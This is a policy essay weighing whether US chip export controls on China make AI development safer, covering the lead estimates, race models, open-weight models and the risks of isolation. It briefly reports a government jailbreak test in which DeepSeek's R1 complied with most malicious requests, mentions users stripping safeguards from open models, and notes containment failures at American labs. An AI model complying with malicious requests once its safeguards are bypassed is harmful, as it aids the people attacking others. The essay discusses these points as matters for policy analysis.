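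Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. But a developer may run tests without publishing the results, and weak safeguards do less harm on a weak model. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that Anthropic apparently tested DeepSeek's earlier V3 and R1 models for national-security dangers and concluded that they posed none.

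### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the gap measure different things.

| What the estimate compares | Gap | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of American and Chinese models, early 2025 | 2 percent, down from 9 percent 13 months earlier | *Mutually Assured Deregulation* |
| Best open-weight and best closed models, 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Späth |
| Best American and best Chinese models, May 2026 | At least several months | Anthropic |
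| Computing power of the chips Huawei and Nvidia make | Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027 | Anthropic |

The gap in test scores between American and Chinese models shrank while the October 2022 export controls were in force, so the controls had not visibly widened the American lead by early 2025. But scores converge when both models can answer most of the questions, even if one is much better at harder work. The gap also depends on the task. British and American testers found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at cyberattacks.

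None of these figures shows how close China would be without controls. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, believes they would have caught up without them. It says they have stayed close through talent, smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation. In one smuggling case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the American lead should grow as the United States closes these routes.

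The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres will test that prediction. Moonshot expects to take at least 12 months between major models, instead of six, if it loses all its overseas compute. The Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho, quoted by Kok and colleagues, expects new Chinese models to arrive much more slowly and thinks the effect will probably worsen in the coming months.

Slowing a rival takes time to produce a long lead. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind and starts advancing at half the American speed. It falls another half a month behind every month, so it is a year behind after one year and two years behind after three. Moonshot is probably an extreme case, however. Overseas data centres supply about 30 percent of Chinese firms' AI compute, and if progress is proportional to compute, losing all of that would make six months of work take a little under nine. A six-month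 gap would then take 20 months to double. It might take longer, because a developer that falls further behind has more to copy.

### Whether American developers can use the lead

A lead over China gives an American company no extra time if another American company is close behind. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, compared with one in China.

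Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and one month ahead of its nearest American one. If it spends three months on extra tests, it will still be five months ahead of the Chinese company but two months behind the American one. Export controls that lengthened its lead over the Chinese company from eight months to eighteen would not change its position relative to the American one.

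In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, each rival limits the leader's safety level to the lead over that rival divided by the rival's enmity, and a leader with several rivals is bound by the lowest limit. With a lead of 0.4 over a foreign rival whose enmity is 0.8, the leader could choose a safety level of up to 0.5. If it also has a lead of 0.05 over a domestic rival whose enmity is 0.2, it can choose only up to 0.25. Doubling the lead over the foreign rival would then make no difference unless the domestic companies slowed down together.

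They had no agreement to do so in September 2026, when Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described "a handful of unencumbered tech companies in an outright race" for customers and investors. Karpf added that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic therefore stands to gain from controls that hold back foreign competitors, and perhaps from a domestic slowdown that begins while it is ahead. This doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to seek estimates of the lead from people with less at stake.

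Amodei accepts that domestic competition is a problem. He proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though he concedes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Without such an agreement, an American company that slows down enough to use much of the country's lead will lose its own lead over domestic competitors. Neither the White House Accord nor Anthropic's training delay is such an agreement.

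Even a coordinated slowdown might be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, he would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

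Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The two men disagree partly about how much safety work remains. If it takes a year or two, a lead of 12 to 24 months could be long enough to finish it, although a country that used its whole lead this way would see its rival catch up just as AI became most dangerous. If the work takes many years, no forecast lead is long enough, and controls can only give countries more time to reach an agreement.

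### Whether controls speed up substitution

Export controls also give China a reason to make its own chips sooner. Kok and colleagues report that the latest rules are likely to turn domestic chips from a back-up plan into a priority for Chinese firms. Anthropic replies that China still can't make the most advanced chips in quantity because it lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and enough high-bandwidth memory. The company cites the forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's.

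Huawei's output can grow even as its share falls. If Nvidia's output tripled over that year, Huawei's would still have grown by half. Huawei can therefore replace Nvidia inside China while its worldwide share shrinks, so both sides of this dispute can be right. For safety, the important date is when China can train frontier models without foreign chips. After that, American controls would no longer slow China, and the United States could no longer offer chips in return for safety commitments.

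Chinese developers can also adapt by getting more from weaker chips and by relying on open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted forks (copies of a project that developers make to use or change it) in the weeks around the US CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the US export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

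Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the group that Jin and colleagues associate with China, or about one extra copy a week for every seven projects. In the American group, they rose by 0.012, or one for every 83 projects. The difference was greatest around the rules that directly restricted compute.

Comparing the two countries removes the effect of anything that interested both equally, such as a popular new model. The study also compares language-model projects with other software, which removes the effect of any general rise in Chinese programming. A sudden change that appears only in Chinese use of language models is therefore some evidence of a response to American policy.

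The study's method of identifying countries weakens this evidence. Jin and colleagues infer a developer's location from the hour of each fork, assigning forks up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub records events in Universal Time. If the researchers didn't convert those times, the Chinese group covers 18 hours of the day, including working hours in India and Europe and the morning in New York. An increase spread evenly over the day would then be three times as large in the Chinese group as in the American one. The actual ratio is about 12, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but many of the "Chinese" forks may have come from elsewhere.

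Four dates is also a small sample, and other events fell close to them. The week before the October 2022 controls, used as the baseline, fell mostly in China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity would probably have risen afterwards anyway. If language-model projects were more popular, the comparison with other software only partly corrects for this. DeepSeek released its V3 model within a month of the December 2024 controls. The CHIPS Act was mainly a subsidy law, so a response to it wouldn't necessarily be a response to closure.

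Jin and colleagues claim only an association between American policy and Chinese behaviour. The short periods they study can show a burst of copying, but not whether China will have better models or chips years later. They also find that Chinese research on using less compute grew relative to American research after 2022. However, they compare numbers of contributions rather than shares of each country's research, so they would find an increase even if Chinese research had grown faster in every area.

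### Open-weight models as a response to closure

A developer with too few chips to serve foreign customers can publish its model for them to run on their own machines, which may well contain American chips. Jin and colleagues argue that restricting access to technology makes open models more valuable because people can run and adapt them without foreign permission. They compare such models to OpenHarmony, the open operating system that Huawei developed after losing access to parts of Google's Android.

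Open release can also win users abroad. Jin and colleagues find that researchers at American companies use Chinese open models in their papers, but American patents hardly ever mention these models. They suspect companies avoid naming them in patents for legal and political reasons.

If closure makes Chinese developers more likely to publish their models, that weakens the argument that controls keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Fewer countries might be able to train a frontier model, but more people could use one that was a few months old and remove its safeguards. Users also keep improving models after release. Jin and colleagues examined 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models on a public leaderboard, 1,792 of which were adapted versions of official releases. The best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat official models of similar size, so safety tests of an official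 release can understate what adapted versions of it will do.

It is unclear how much closure contributes to open release. China's government was promoting open-source software in 2015, well before the chip controls, and Meta published its Llama models without being shut out of any comparable market. More recent evidence is mixed. Moonshot and Zhipu have become more open, according to Jin and colleagues, but Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models private. Moonshot published Kimi K3 about two months later. Companies that need revenue have a reason to stop giving models away, and a compute shortage could add to that pressure.

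### The case against isolating a rival

A country that expects no benefit from its rival's success has less to lose by taking risks with its own AI, which corresponds to higher enmity in the race models. It may also know less about safety. Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that American policy has blocked progress on international safety rules, which can't work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. He recalls that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

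*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research much harder. Such research would increase the chance that whoever deploys superintelligence first knows how to align it. Unlike a policy of staying ahead, sharing a safety method therefore protects Americans even if they lose the race.

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts but thinks they are most productive when the United States has a large lead. The new dialogue between the two governments hasn't yet produced an agreement that would show whether a larger American lead makes China more willing to compromise.

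A large lead could instead frighten China into acting. Bauschard writes that it might look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that raises the same concern as Triolo, that China could move against Taiwan or American AI projects. If so, a longer lead would give American developers more time for tests but also make an attack on them more likely.

### What open trade would speed up

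Selling China more chips would also carry risks. Anthropic says the Chinese armed forces already buy DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks, and that they could field a new capability within weeks. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, open trade would speed up Chinese AI without preserving China's dependence on American suppliers.

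Triolo replies that no Chinese company linked to the armed forces would send sensitive data to a foreign data centre. This weakens the military case for restricting overseas cloud services in particular. But the armed forces could still use a model that a civilian company had trained abroad, without sending any of their own data there.

Bauschard accepts that the United States needs to keep pace with China but argues that a better model doesn't automatically give a country military dominance. AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. He would ask whether an advantage works outside a test, whether the other side can counter it, and how long it will last. By this standard, a chip sale that slightly raises Chinese chatbots' scores may matter little, while one that lets China attack American networks before anyone can defend them would matter a great deal.

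Amodei also argues on safety grounds against letting China lead. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". The containment failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies are hard to reconcile with the claim that US companies are carefully preventing these risks, and slowing a less careful rival reduces danger only if the leading developer is careful enough.

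### When controls reduce the risk

Controls are most likely to make AI development safer if American companies can slow down together under enforced rules, because they can then use a longer lead over China for safety work. The controls must also lengthen that lead proportionally more than they increase China's enmity, and the safety work must either fit into the time gained or limit the danger until the two countries reach an agreement. The case for controls is stronger if the developers they hold back are less careful than the leaders and don't respond by publishing more powerful models.

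Controls are likely to raise the risk if American companies keep racing one another, because the longer lead then goes unused while China has more reason to take risks. They also do harm if they lead China to stop needing foreign chips sooner, or if they make both countries hide their progress. A short lead over a rival that then becomes self-sufficient and more secretive could be worse than no lead.

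The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for safety measures that it can verify. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which would rule out this offer. The proposed law against Blackwell sales would also limit a president's power to make it. An offer of chips may appeal less to China than it once did, since Chinese officials are already holding back H200s that the United States has approved.
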